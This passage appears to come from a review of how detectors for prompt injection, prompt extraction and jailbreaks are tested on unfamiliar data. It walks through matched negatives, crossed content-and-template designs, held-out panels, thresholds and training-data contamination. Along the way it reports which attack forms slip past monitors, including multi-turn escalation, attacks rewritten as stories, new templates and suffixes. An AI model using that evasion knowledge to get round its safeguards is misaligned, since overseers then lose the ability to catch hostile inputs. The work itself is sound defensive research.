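Kale and Vishwanath then added such cases to the training data. For every attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as benign examples (matched negatives) and the plain-text version as a malicious one. They also added all the other moments from clean runs. The notices in the test look-alikes came from a separate half of the pool, and no probe trained on harmless instructions.

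The table gives the share of each type of test case that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. Each figure is the median over the six language models. "Successful attacks" are real attacks that the agent obeyed.

| Test case | Seen applications, standard probe | Seen applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard probe | New applications, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
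| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Successful attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |

In seen applications, false alarms fell sharply and the probe still caught nearly all the attacks. On the usual test, both kinds of probe had AUCs of about 0.99 or higher in these applications, so that test could not have revealed the improvement.

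Part of the improvement came from a change in how Kale and Vishwanath trained the probe. With the standard data, their new classifier flagged 59% of clean twins in seen applications, down from 80% with the old one. Training the new classifier on the new data lowered the rate to 17%.

They also added each ingredient on its own, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. These are the results in seen applications:

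| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Adding clean twins removed most of the reliance on position, and adding look-alikes removed most of the reliance on formatting. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than the twins did, so the twins' benefit came from matching the moments, not just from more benign data.

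The fix for formatting only partly generalized to other attack templates. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 49% of them in seen applications, down from 92% without matched negatives. The probe trained with matched negatives flagged only 11% for the template whose look-alikes were in its training data.

Matched negatives can also fail to remove a shortcut. AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application, such as a single account number for the bank. In seen applications, the same number can appear in both training and test attacks, while the clean twins and look-alikes don't contain it. A probe could therefore separate all the matched cases by detecting the account number. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that some of the detection in seen applications may depend on these strings. A harmless notice that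 mentions the attacker's account would test this, as would attacks with new accounts.

### The cost in new applications

In new applications, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95%. Much of this gap comes from the threshold, because the matched-negative probe's scores were lower overall in new applications and more attacks fell below 0.5. That probe still ranked plain-text attacks against their clean twins better than the standard probe did (a median AUC of 0.85 against 0.78).

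Changing the threshold does not give a clear winner either. Kale and Vishwanath tried one threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications and another that flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the new application. Neither requires labelled attacks from the new application.

| Threshold set on | Successful attacks caught in new applications, standard probe | With matched negatives |
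|---|---|---|
| Training applications | 80% | 82% |
| The new application | 87% | 74% |

When the threshold was set using the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more attacks at a similar false-alarm rate. Kale and Vishwanath explain that this threshold is strict enough to sit above the scores of most clean twins, so the probe's reliance on position does little harm. An operator who can collect normal traffic before turning the probe on might do better with the standard version, as long as that traffic contains few harmless instructions or look-alikes.

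At the default threshold, false alarms would add a lot of work for a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath assume that this check examines everything the probe flags, and that 1% of tool outputs contain attacks. Per million tool outputs in seen applications, the standard probe would flag a median of 315,000, and the probe trained with matched negatives would flag a median of 74,000.

Results in new applications also depended heavily on the language model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it from 59% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B. On Qwen3.5-9B, both probes caught few attacks (23% and 31%). Training on three applications instead of two changed the AUC against clean twins by at most 0.04. But many of the missed attacks would have done no damage. For four of the six models, the agent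 obeyed far fewer of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught.

When trained with the matched data, a simple classifier that reads only the words of the latest tool output had a median AUC of 0.99 for telling real attacks from clean twins in new applications, compared with 0.92 for the probe. But its AUC for plain-text attacks was only 0.78. Holding out applications changes the tasks and the data but keeps the attack templates, so a classifier can still recognise the wording of the formatted block. Testing whether it can detect attacks without that wording requires holding out templates too.

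### Ranking a pair and choosing a threshold

Matched pairs allow two different measurements, and the more flattering one can mislead. Suppose that a probe gives these scores:

| | Attack | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each attack scores higher than its harmless partner, so the probe ranks 100% of the pairs correctly. The AUC is 0.75 because it compares every attack with every harmless example, and the attack at 0.5 scores below the harmless example at 0.7. No threshold catches both attacks without also flagging that harmless example.

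The same thing happens with real probes. On Schwarz's 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, the share of correctly ranked pairs was 0.829 to 0.929, while the AUC was 0.701 to 0.860. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%. Li and colleagues compared malicious banners on web pages with harmless instructions in banners of the same size, colour and position. The malicious banner scored higher in 90% of pairs, but the AUC was 0.718. A deployed classifier scores each input without a matched partner to compare it with, so the AUC is closer to its real task.

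The banner experiment also shows why one kind of control is rarely enough. The probe separated malicious banners from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998, and from blank rectangles in the same place with an AUC of 0.990, so it was not merely detecting that something covered the page. That control alone would have suggested that the probe responded to the meaning of the text. But the probe scored 0.489, no better than chance, against banners of scrambled characters. Li and colleagues had only 20 test runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the scrambled banners runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe may still have responded to meaning to some extent.

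Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, apply matching on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them found on real websites, and a copy of each page without the injection. The copies keep topic, layout and source the same in both classes, and the team trained its own detectors on these pairs. If s⁺ is the score of the attacked page and s⁻ the score of its copy, the training loss for a pair is

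loss = ½ (error on attacked page + error on copy) + λ · softplus(m − s⁺ + s⁻)

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and grows for positive ones. The last term therefore penalises the detector unless the attacked page outscores its copy by a margin set by m, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The other terms train the detector to judge each page on its own, as it must when deployed.

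The text detector wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of benign pages, depending on the page format. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which received only a prompt describing the task, wrongly flagged 13.8% to 15.1%. The comparison favours the text detector, which was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, and it doesn't measure how much the pairing contributed.

The copies in BrowseSafe++ are like clean twins, but the benchmark has nothing like the look-alikes, which have harmless text where the injection was. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiment, adding clean twins alone left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each page to protect privacy while leaving the injection unchanged, so a detector might partly learn to notice text that doesn't match the page's style. Inserting harmless, unrewritten text into the copies would test for both problems.

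### Crossing content with attack templates

In the toy corpus, a tester can't change the attack without changing the text around it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Model's Tell* with a crossed design. They study attempts to extract hidden text, either a system prompt or retrieved documents. Each attack combines a piece of hidden text (the content) with an attack template, and any template can go with any content. They set aside 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the templates, train on combinations of the rest, and test on all four combinations of seen and unseen prompts and templates.

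Their detector, LeakGauge, takes the input and appends a sentence about disclosing the hidden text. It records the probability the language model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a small neural network turns these probabilities into a score. For comparison, a variant called End20 drops the added sentence and uses the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens.

The table shows AUCs for system prompts, averaged over eleven language models:

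| | Familiar attack templates | New attack templates |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar system prompts** | End20: 0.974; LeakGauge: 0.983 | End20: 0.764; LeakGauge: 0.973 |
| **New system prompts** | End20: 0.971; LeakGauge: 0.977 | End20: 0.753; LeakGauge: 0.966 |

The top-left cell is an in-distribution test. Its combinations are new, but the detector has trained on every template and system prompt in them. Moving down the left column changes only the content and lowers End20's score by just 0.003. Moving across the top row changes only the templates and lowers the score by 0.210. End20 evidently depends on the wording of the attacks and very little on the system prompts.

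The bottom-right cell changes both. On its own, it would show that End20 fails somewhere but not why. Compared with the other three cells, it shows whether the two changes make each other worse. Here the total loss is 0.221, close to the sum of the separate losses (0.213), so the changes barely interact. A much larger loss would have suggested that the detector could handle new templates only when it recognised the content, or new content only when it recognised the template.

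On Llama-4-Scout, End20 had an AUC of 0.986 with new system prompts and 0.557 with new templates. A developer who held out only system prompts would have judged it excellent and missed its poor performance on new templates.

How much new content affects performance depends on how different it is from the training content. For retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues trained on encyclopedia articles and financial text, then tested on emails, biomedical documents and scientific claims. New content alone lowered End20's average AUC from 0.973 to 0.951, new templates alone lowered it to 0.864, and both together lowered it to 0.824. LeakGauge's average AUC was at least 0.985 in all four combinations of old and new content and templates.

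The design still does not vary the kind of benign query. In the system-prompt test, every benign query comes from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. Unlike the attacks, these questions do not ask the model to do something with text it has been given. None of the four cells includes a user who innocently asks for a summary or translation of earlier text, which would be the equivalent of a harmless look-alike. LeakGauge's high scores might fall if such requests were included. Adding the kind of benign query as a third factor would turn the four cells into eight.

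Dong and colleagues tested the combinations of application, template and system prompt needed for a crossed analysis, but the groups they report overlap. Their "held-out attacks" group contains 44 combinations. In 14 of these, only the template is new, and in the other 30 the application or the system prompt is new as well. A low score for the group could therefore come from any of the three factors. Reporting the 14 separately would isolate the effect of the templates without new experiments.

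### Many prompts built on one request

A test set can contain hundreds of attacks and still hold one important factor fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues found this in SAA, one of their twelve jailbreak families. Its 500 test prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, the text at the end. Their main detector, MTK, almost always missed this family on Llama-3-8B despite a high AUC. Because the underlying request did not vary, that result could have been specific to it.

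They therefore built a new set, SAA-850, of 850 different requests, with 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI. They put each request into the original template with one of the original suffixes, and also tested the same requests without the suffixes. Each cell gives the AUC, then recall at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

| Language model | One request | 850 requests | 850 requests, no suffix |
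|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.942; 11.4% | 0.940; 11.2% | 0.979; 93.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.851; 0.7% | 0.986; 96.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.981; 100% | 0.978; 99.9% | 0.978; 99.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.850; 2.6% | 0.745; 1.8% | 0.781; 6.7% |

Recall hardly changed, so the misses were not specific to the original request. But AUC fell by 0.067 on Llama-3 and 0.105 on Vicuna, so testing on a single request had overstated how well the detector ranked prompts on those models.

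Removing the suffix while keeping the requests fixed isolates the suffix's effect. Without the suffix, recall rose from almost zero to more than 90% on the two Llama models. On Vicuna it stayed below 7%, so the suffix can't be the main reason for the misses there. Results on the original SAA prompts alone could not have shown whether the suffix was the main reason, because the request never varied.

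The rebuilt set happened to confirm the low recall, but nobody could have known that from the original 500 prompts. If a detector responds mainly to the request, then 500 versions of one request will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For n prompts in equal groups of m, it is roughly

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 500 prompts made from 10 requests, with 50 versions of each. If all the versions of a request give the same result, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 10. Even with ρ at 0.2, it is only about 46. If the detector catches half the prompts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 500 independent prompts, 7 for 46 and 16 for 10.

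With a single request, ρ cannot be estimated because there is no second group to compare. The 11.4% recall on Llama-2 has a conventional 95% interval of about 9% to 14%, but this reflects only uncertainty about other suffixes on the same request, not how recall would vary across requests.

SAA-850 solves this for requests but not for attacks, because all 850 prompts use one attack design. The requests may also be less varied than you would expect from their number, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, 100 of which come from AdvBench. SAA-850 uses all 520 AdvBench requests, so some of them are probably among MTK's reference prompts in their plain form.

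The same counting problem affects the other studies. In *The Model's Tell*, the cell for new templates and familiar system prompts contains 3,700 attacks, but they come from only about 25 templates (30% of 83). A single template that the detector handles badly could account for about 4% of the attacks in that cell. In Kale and Vishwanath's training data for seen applications, 445 to 584 attacks share only 111 to 139 distinct clean twins, because attacks on the same user task can have the same twin. They allow for this repetition by resampling whole user tasks and attacker tasks when they compute confidence intervals. The intervals are wide. On Gemma-4-31B in new applications, the probe trained with matched negatives caught 69% of successful attacks, with an interval from 43% to 90%.

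What a tester needs to hold out also depends on what the dataset repeats. *DriftNet* (2026) uses 12,536 agent runs that repeat a limited set of task templates. It puts each template in only one part of the split, so that a detector can't score well by recognising the task.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) builds its injections from five kinds of interchangeable parts and sets aside 30% of each kind in each of ten folds. Its detector caught 88.0% of the injections made from unseen parts, with 4.7% false positives. The paper acknowledges that the split separates wordings but not the attackers' underlying goals. The 88.0% therefore measures how well the detector handles new wording for goals that may also appear in training.

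## Fixed panels of held-out sources

The tester sets aside a fixed panel of sources, trains one classifier on the rest, and tests it on every source in the panel. This takes one round of training, compared with 17 for LODO on Fomin's corpus, so it suits classifiers that need a lot of compute to train. A developer can also pick test sources that resemble the changes expected in deployment.

### Nine test sets for Gemini's probes

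Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a fixed panel to develop probes that detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn attacks. They tested the probes on nine sets, and no prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test data.

| Test set | Contents | Similar data in training? |
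|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Users' coding requests | Yes |
| Harmless security prompts | Requests to explain a past breach or review code for flaws | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Several turns about security that never become malicious | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests attached to whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short attacks | Requests for help with a cyberattack, under 10,000 tokens | Yes |
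| Long attacks | A harmful request before, after or among code repositories | No |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start innocently and escalate | Yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | Known jailbreak methods applied to the short attacks | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | No |

Even the sets marked "yes" differ somewhat from the training data. For example, the ordinary training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while the test prompts come from another and are all about coding.

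Length was the change that caused the most trouble. A probe scores every token and has to combine the scores into one. The linear probe averages them, so a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a huge number of harmless tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that looks at ten tokens at a time. In simplified form, with v for a token's score and α for its weight:

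window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, over ten consecutive tokens

prompt score = the highest window score in the prompt

A short harmful passage can now raise the score no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. The table shows error rates for this rolling-window probe and four other classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a written prompt and had no special training for the task.

| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts too | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
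|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security prompts | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
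| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe got nearly the same result without any long training prompts. One probe that used the single highest token score instead of a ten-token average missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a harmless prompt to score high.

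Neither fix did much for the other hard sets. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of rewritten ones, and no classifier was best on all nine sets. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The attention and rolling-window probes had the same training data, so comparing them tests the effect of architecture directly. The evidence for varied data comes mainly from the run with long prompts. Training with and without the 41 multi-turn attacks, or with many more of them, would show whether varied data also helps with conversations.

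A single overall score hides much of this. Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. By this measure, the rolling-window probe had an error of 2.6% and the attention probe only 3.5%, even though the attention probe misses seven in eight long attacks. The paper says each miss rate has a weight of 5, but the published totals fit a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2% for the rolling-window probe and 7.3% for the attention probe.

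### Panels with lopsided classes

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) trained four classifiers on 18 datasets and held out nine others. The held-out panel has 10,327 benign prompts and 376 malicious ones. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's reported recall and precision.

| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, held-out | Recall, familiar data | Recall, held-out | False positives, familiar data | False positives, held-out |
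|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.8% | 97.9% | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 98.2% | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 99.1% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The random forest, whose only input is which words a prompt contains, was more accurate on the held-out panel than on the familiar test set, though it caught far fewer attacks. Attacks make up 16% of the familiar test set and 3.5% of the panel, so a classifier that flags nothing would be 84% accurate on the test set and 96.5% accurate on the panel. On the panel, the random forest ties for first place in accuracy but has by far the lowest recall.

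DeBERTa kept most of its recall, but its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold from 0.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. Part of that fall came from the scarcity of attacks in the panel. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.4%, precision would have been about 89%, so most of the fall came from the classifier flagging more unfamiliar benign text.

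In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained on four jailbreak sources and held out five. The held-out panel has the opposite imbalance, with 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones, so a classifier that flags every prompt would score 97% accuracy and an F1 of 0.985.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Benign prompts wrongly flagged, of 100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
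| Flag everything | 100% | 100 | 0.985 |
| Mamba-130M | 97.5% | 42 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.5% | about 20 | 0.795 |
| DeBERTa | 47.9% | about 20 | 0.645 |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 27.0% | 7 | 0.424 |

The F1 ranking of these classifiers depends almost entirely on how much they flag. PromptGuard, a ready-made guardrail, flagged all 100 benign prompts and still had an F1 of 0.984, higher than every classifier the team trained. The benign prompts all come from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar themes, so a classifier's false-positive rate on them is a poor guide to its rate on ordinary traffic.

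Mamba-130M, a small language model built on an alternative to the transformer, appears to be the best of the trained classifiers, but its test sources may not have been unseen. Majhi and colleagues also test on a random split that mixes all nine sources, and they use one Mamba checkpoint for both tests. If its jailbreak training data came from the mixed split, it had already trained on the five "held-out" sources. Training on the mixed split instead raised Gemma's F1 from 0.795 to 0.997, which shows how much that overlap could help. The mixed split puts 70% of the prompts into training, so Gemma had probably trained on about 70% of the test prompts themselves.

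### Three panels and three winners

Balanced classes remove these distortions, but the choice of sources can still determine which classifier scores best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, then tested them on three panels with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. They ranked the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts, and also measured recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

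| Panel | Prompts | Best macro-F1 | Its recall at 5% false positives | A rival with higher recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks and Alpaca instructions | 768 | DeBERTa (0.753) | 52.2% | RoBERTa with structural rules (58.8%) |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 678 | Word-based classifier (0.808) | 54.5% | DeBERTa (60.0%) |
| Qualifire | 3,986 | Sentence embeddings with structural rules (0.730) | 23.6% | RoBERTa with structural rules (30.5%) |

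The structural rules match patterns such as attempts to cancel earlier instructions or text that imitates a system message. The detector with the best macro-F1 differs from panel to panel, and on each panel another detector outperforms it at a 5% false-positive rate.

The word-based classifier was close to useless on the HarmBench panel, with a macro-F1 of 0.496, but scored highest on the second panel. It even did better on that unseen panel than on held-back prompts from its own training sources (0.595). Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the injections in the second panel contain unusually revealing words.

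They also gave this classifier a few extra features that mark phrases typical of attacks, such as references to the system prompt. On the HarmBench panel, macro-F1 rose to 0.563, so a developer with only that panel would have kept the features. On the second panel, macro-F1 fell to 0.621, and recall at 5% false positives dropped from 54.5% to 4.7%. The second panel's benign prompts come from NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words like "ignore", so the new features fired on both attacks and benign prompts.

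Results also depended on the training sample. Akinrele and Gowda repeated each test with three random splits of the training sources. Across these splits, DeBERTa's recall on the second panel averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

### Checking that a source is new

A held-out source can still contain prompts like those in the training data. Akinrele and Gowda standardised spacing and characters, then removed training prompts that matched panel prompts, but such a filter misses paraphrases. They trained on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench, and Fomin's category test suggests that training on one of these can greatly raise recall on the other.

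Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, set numerical limits on overlap before admitting a source. The audit compares each attack source with all the other attack sources, and each benign source with all the other benign ones. It has two parts:

- **Shared word sequences.** Narendra puts the text in lower case, splits it at spaces and lists every run of 13 consecutive words. At most 5% of a source's prompts may share such a run with another source.
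- **Nearest neighbours.** An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Narendra finds each prompt's closest match in the other sources by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. At most 5% of prompts may have a match at 0.85 or above.

The second check, for close paraphrases, is necessary because a prompt of fewer than 13 words can't share a 13-word run with anything. AdvBench had little overlap by the first measure, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase elsewhere. About 10% of HarmBench's prompts did too, and Narendra rejected both datasets. Three benign candidates, including OpenOrca, failed the first check because they reuse instruction templates. The 14 admitted sources were far below the limits, with at most 0.07% of prompts sharing a 13-word run and at most 0.87% having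 a close paraphrase.

The audit can miss overlap between sources, especially for indirect injections. If two collections planted the same eight-word instruction in different emails, the instruction would be too short for the first check to detect, and the emails could dominate the vectors in the second. This may partly explain why the four indirect-injection sources showed no overlap by either measure. The audit also doesn't measure whether two sources contain the same kind of attack, which can matter more than copied text.

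Dropping a whole source also discards any prompts that don't overlap with the training data. For their long attacks, Kramár and colleagues instead removed only the overlapping prompts. They had built 2,147 long prompts around short harmful requests, and 1,711 of these prompts (about four fifths) contained a request that also appeared in the training data. Removing them left 436, and the published miss rates are consistent with a final test set of about 231.

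Narendra also trains every classifier on 1,500 attacks and 1,500 benign prompts, whichever sources are left. In Fomin's LODO test, holding out BIPIA removes 15,000 examples and holding out HarmBench removes 400, so the folds differ in training size as well as in which source is missing. Fixing the size removes that difference but discards data when the remaining sources are large.

Narendra applies these rules to rotating folds, each of which holds out one attack source and one benign source, so every fold has both classes. The resulting probes averaged 77% to 84% balanced accuracy (the mean of accuracy on attacks and accuracy on benign prompts) for direct attacks and 91% to 92% for indirect ones. The audit and the fixed training size would work equally well for a fixed panel.

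### Thresholds on new sources

A classifier can fail on a new source because it ranks attacks below benign prompts, or because it ranks them well but its threshold is in the wrong place. Comparing AUC with recall helps distinguish the two. The random forest of Zizzo and colleagues had an AUC of 0.951 on the held-out data, slightly above BERT's 0.945, but its recall was 39.6% against BERT's 74.7%. It also raised almost no false alarms, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. Akinrele and Gowda's word-based classifier had an AUC of only 0.673 on the HarmBench panel, so no threshold could have given it both high recall and few false alarms.

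In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, but the reported accuracies all use 0.5. Where the best threshold is 0.01, many attacks may score far below 0.5 and still score higher than most benign prompts. An operator can't find the best threshold for a new source without labelled examples from it.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that contains only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. They did this twice, with misses weighted at 5 and at 1. The lower weight tolerates more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. These are the results for the rolling-window probe:

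| | Misses weighted at 5 | Misses weighted at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

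A developer who looked only at short prompts would see the change in weighting lower false alarms by half a point and raise misses by 8 points. On rewritten attacks, the same change raises misses by 27 points. The weighting also influenced which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the two columns may come from different runs of the same design.

Validation data from known sources was also a poor way to pick the best run. For the plain attention probe, the run with the lowest validation error had an overall test error of 3.5%. The best of the 100 runs had 1.8%, but the team could identify it only from the test results.

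Small validation sets also make it hard to set thresholds for low false-positive rates. Akinrele and Gowda chose the thresholds for their macro-F1 scores on 149 validation prompts, of which 41 were benign, and then kept them fixed. One false alarm among 41 is a rate of 2.4%, so these prompts could not have supported a threshold for 1% false positives. Their recall figures at 5% false positives use thresholds set on each test panel itself, which an operator facing a new source could not do.

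### Confident mistakes

Some systems use a classifier's score to decide whether to check a prompt again. Majhi and colleagues built one in which a fast word-based classifier allows prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65, and sends the rest to a Mamba model. This works only if the prompts that the fast classifier would misclassify score between those two thresholds.

On the held-out panel, the fast classifier was often confidently wrong. Together with a simple keyword filter, it missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%). Mamba caught 397 of these, leaving 1,910 undetected. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes, but Mamba receives only inputs in the uncertain band, so the 397 it caught must have been uncertain. The fast classifier was therefore confidently wrong on at most 60% of the attacks, which is still enough to defeat the system. Majhi and colleagues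 attribute the problem to vocabulary. Words that never appeared in training carry almost no weight, so an attack made of new words looks harmless.

A calibrated classifier is one whose scores match observed frequencies, so that 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 are attacks. Calibration on known sources can fail on new ones even if the classifier reads each prompt as well as before, because the proportion of attacks changes. If nothing else changes, the odds that a prompt is an attack become

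new odds = old odds × (attack odds in new data / attack odds in training data)

About half of Majhi and colleagues' training prompts were attacks, so the odds of an attack in training were close to 1. On their panel, the odds are 3,196 to 100, or about 32. A score of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 0.54 in the training data and about 17 on the panel, so 95% of panel prompts with that score would be attacks. In a deployment where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same correction lowers the probability, and a prompt with a score of 0.9 would have less than a 1% chance of being an attack.

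Correcting for the frequency of attacks can't explain the missed attacks, because recall is computed over attacks alone and doesn't depend on their proportion in the panel. A classifier that misses 72% of attacks from new sources scores them differently from attacks from familiar sources, and the correction would not tell an operator which prompts to recheck.

### What a fixed panel gains and loses against LODO

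The clearest advantage of a fixed panel is that it takes less compute. Akinrele and Gowda could fine-tune DeBERTa three times to see how much the training sample mattered, whereas a single leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test on 17 datasets would have needed 17 runs. A panel can also include data that would take too much compute to train on, such as Gemini's million-token prompts.

All results in a fixed panel come from one classifier, so an AUC over the whole panel doesn't compare scores from separately trained classifiers, which is what complicates a pooled AUC in LODO. The developer can also deploy the exact classifier that was tested. After LODO, a developer usually trains a final classifier on all the data, and that classifier was not tested in any fold.

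The main drawback of a fixed panel is that sources in the training set are never tested as unseen data. The result also depends on which sources the tester held out. Majhi and colleagues held out five of nine sources, one of 126 possible sets of five. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing holds out each source in turn.

Panel scores alone also can't show whether a classifier makes errors on a source because it is unfamiliar or because it is difficult. The control described earlier, which adds half of each panel source to training, takes only one more round and would distinguish the two more clearly than Gemma's increase from 0.795 to 0.997.

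A fixed panel also becomes a weaker test as developers use its results to make design decisions. Kramár and colleagues looked for better probe designs with an automated search that scored candidates partly on long attacks. They also changed the weight on misses after seeing how many attacks their probes let through. These decisions were sensible, but each one fit the probes a little more closely to the panel. LODO has the same weakness, as Fomin's choice of layer showed. With a fixed panel, though, the tester can easily keep a few sources unused until every design decision is final.

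## Testing finished guardrails whose training data is unknown

An outside evaluator can't retrain a released guardrail while excluding a given dataset, and often can't find out whether a public benchmark was in its training data. A high score on that benchmark may therefore be an in-distribution result mistaken for an out-of-distribution one. Evaluators can write new prompts, and developers can test on private data, but in both cases it remains disputable why a guardrail scored well or badly.

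### How much overlap there is

Liu found enough published training data to audit only two of fifteen released detectors. Even the detailed *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) leaves out some sources. It describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built 1.19 million training examples, partly by having language models expand a set of seed prompts, but does not name where the seed prompts came from. Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 of up to 100% on HarmBench, and an outsider can't tell whether the seed prompts included HarmBench's requests.

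Developers can check their own training data for overlap with test sets, and some find a lot. In an audit after training, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public safety benchmark, overlapped the guardrail's training corpus, including 176 that matched word for word. It also found 27.1% overlap for a Russian set of prompt injections but only 0.07% for an English set translated from the same originals. Text matching doesn't detect translations, but a multilingual model may well benefit from having trained on them.

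Contamination can also come from pretraining, before anyone trains the model as a classifier. Goehausen and Sousa argue that Deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model, including their own. This contamination is probably weaker, because the model was not trained to label those prompts.

Overlap between training and test data does not always raise a score. PIGuard was trained on many of InjecAgent's attacks in the form of short prompts. Liu found that it caught 52.1% of tool outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of tool outputs containing attacks absent from its training data.

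### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The public prompts are mostly jailbreaks collected online and harmless conversations, plus 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. More than half of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or corporate business.

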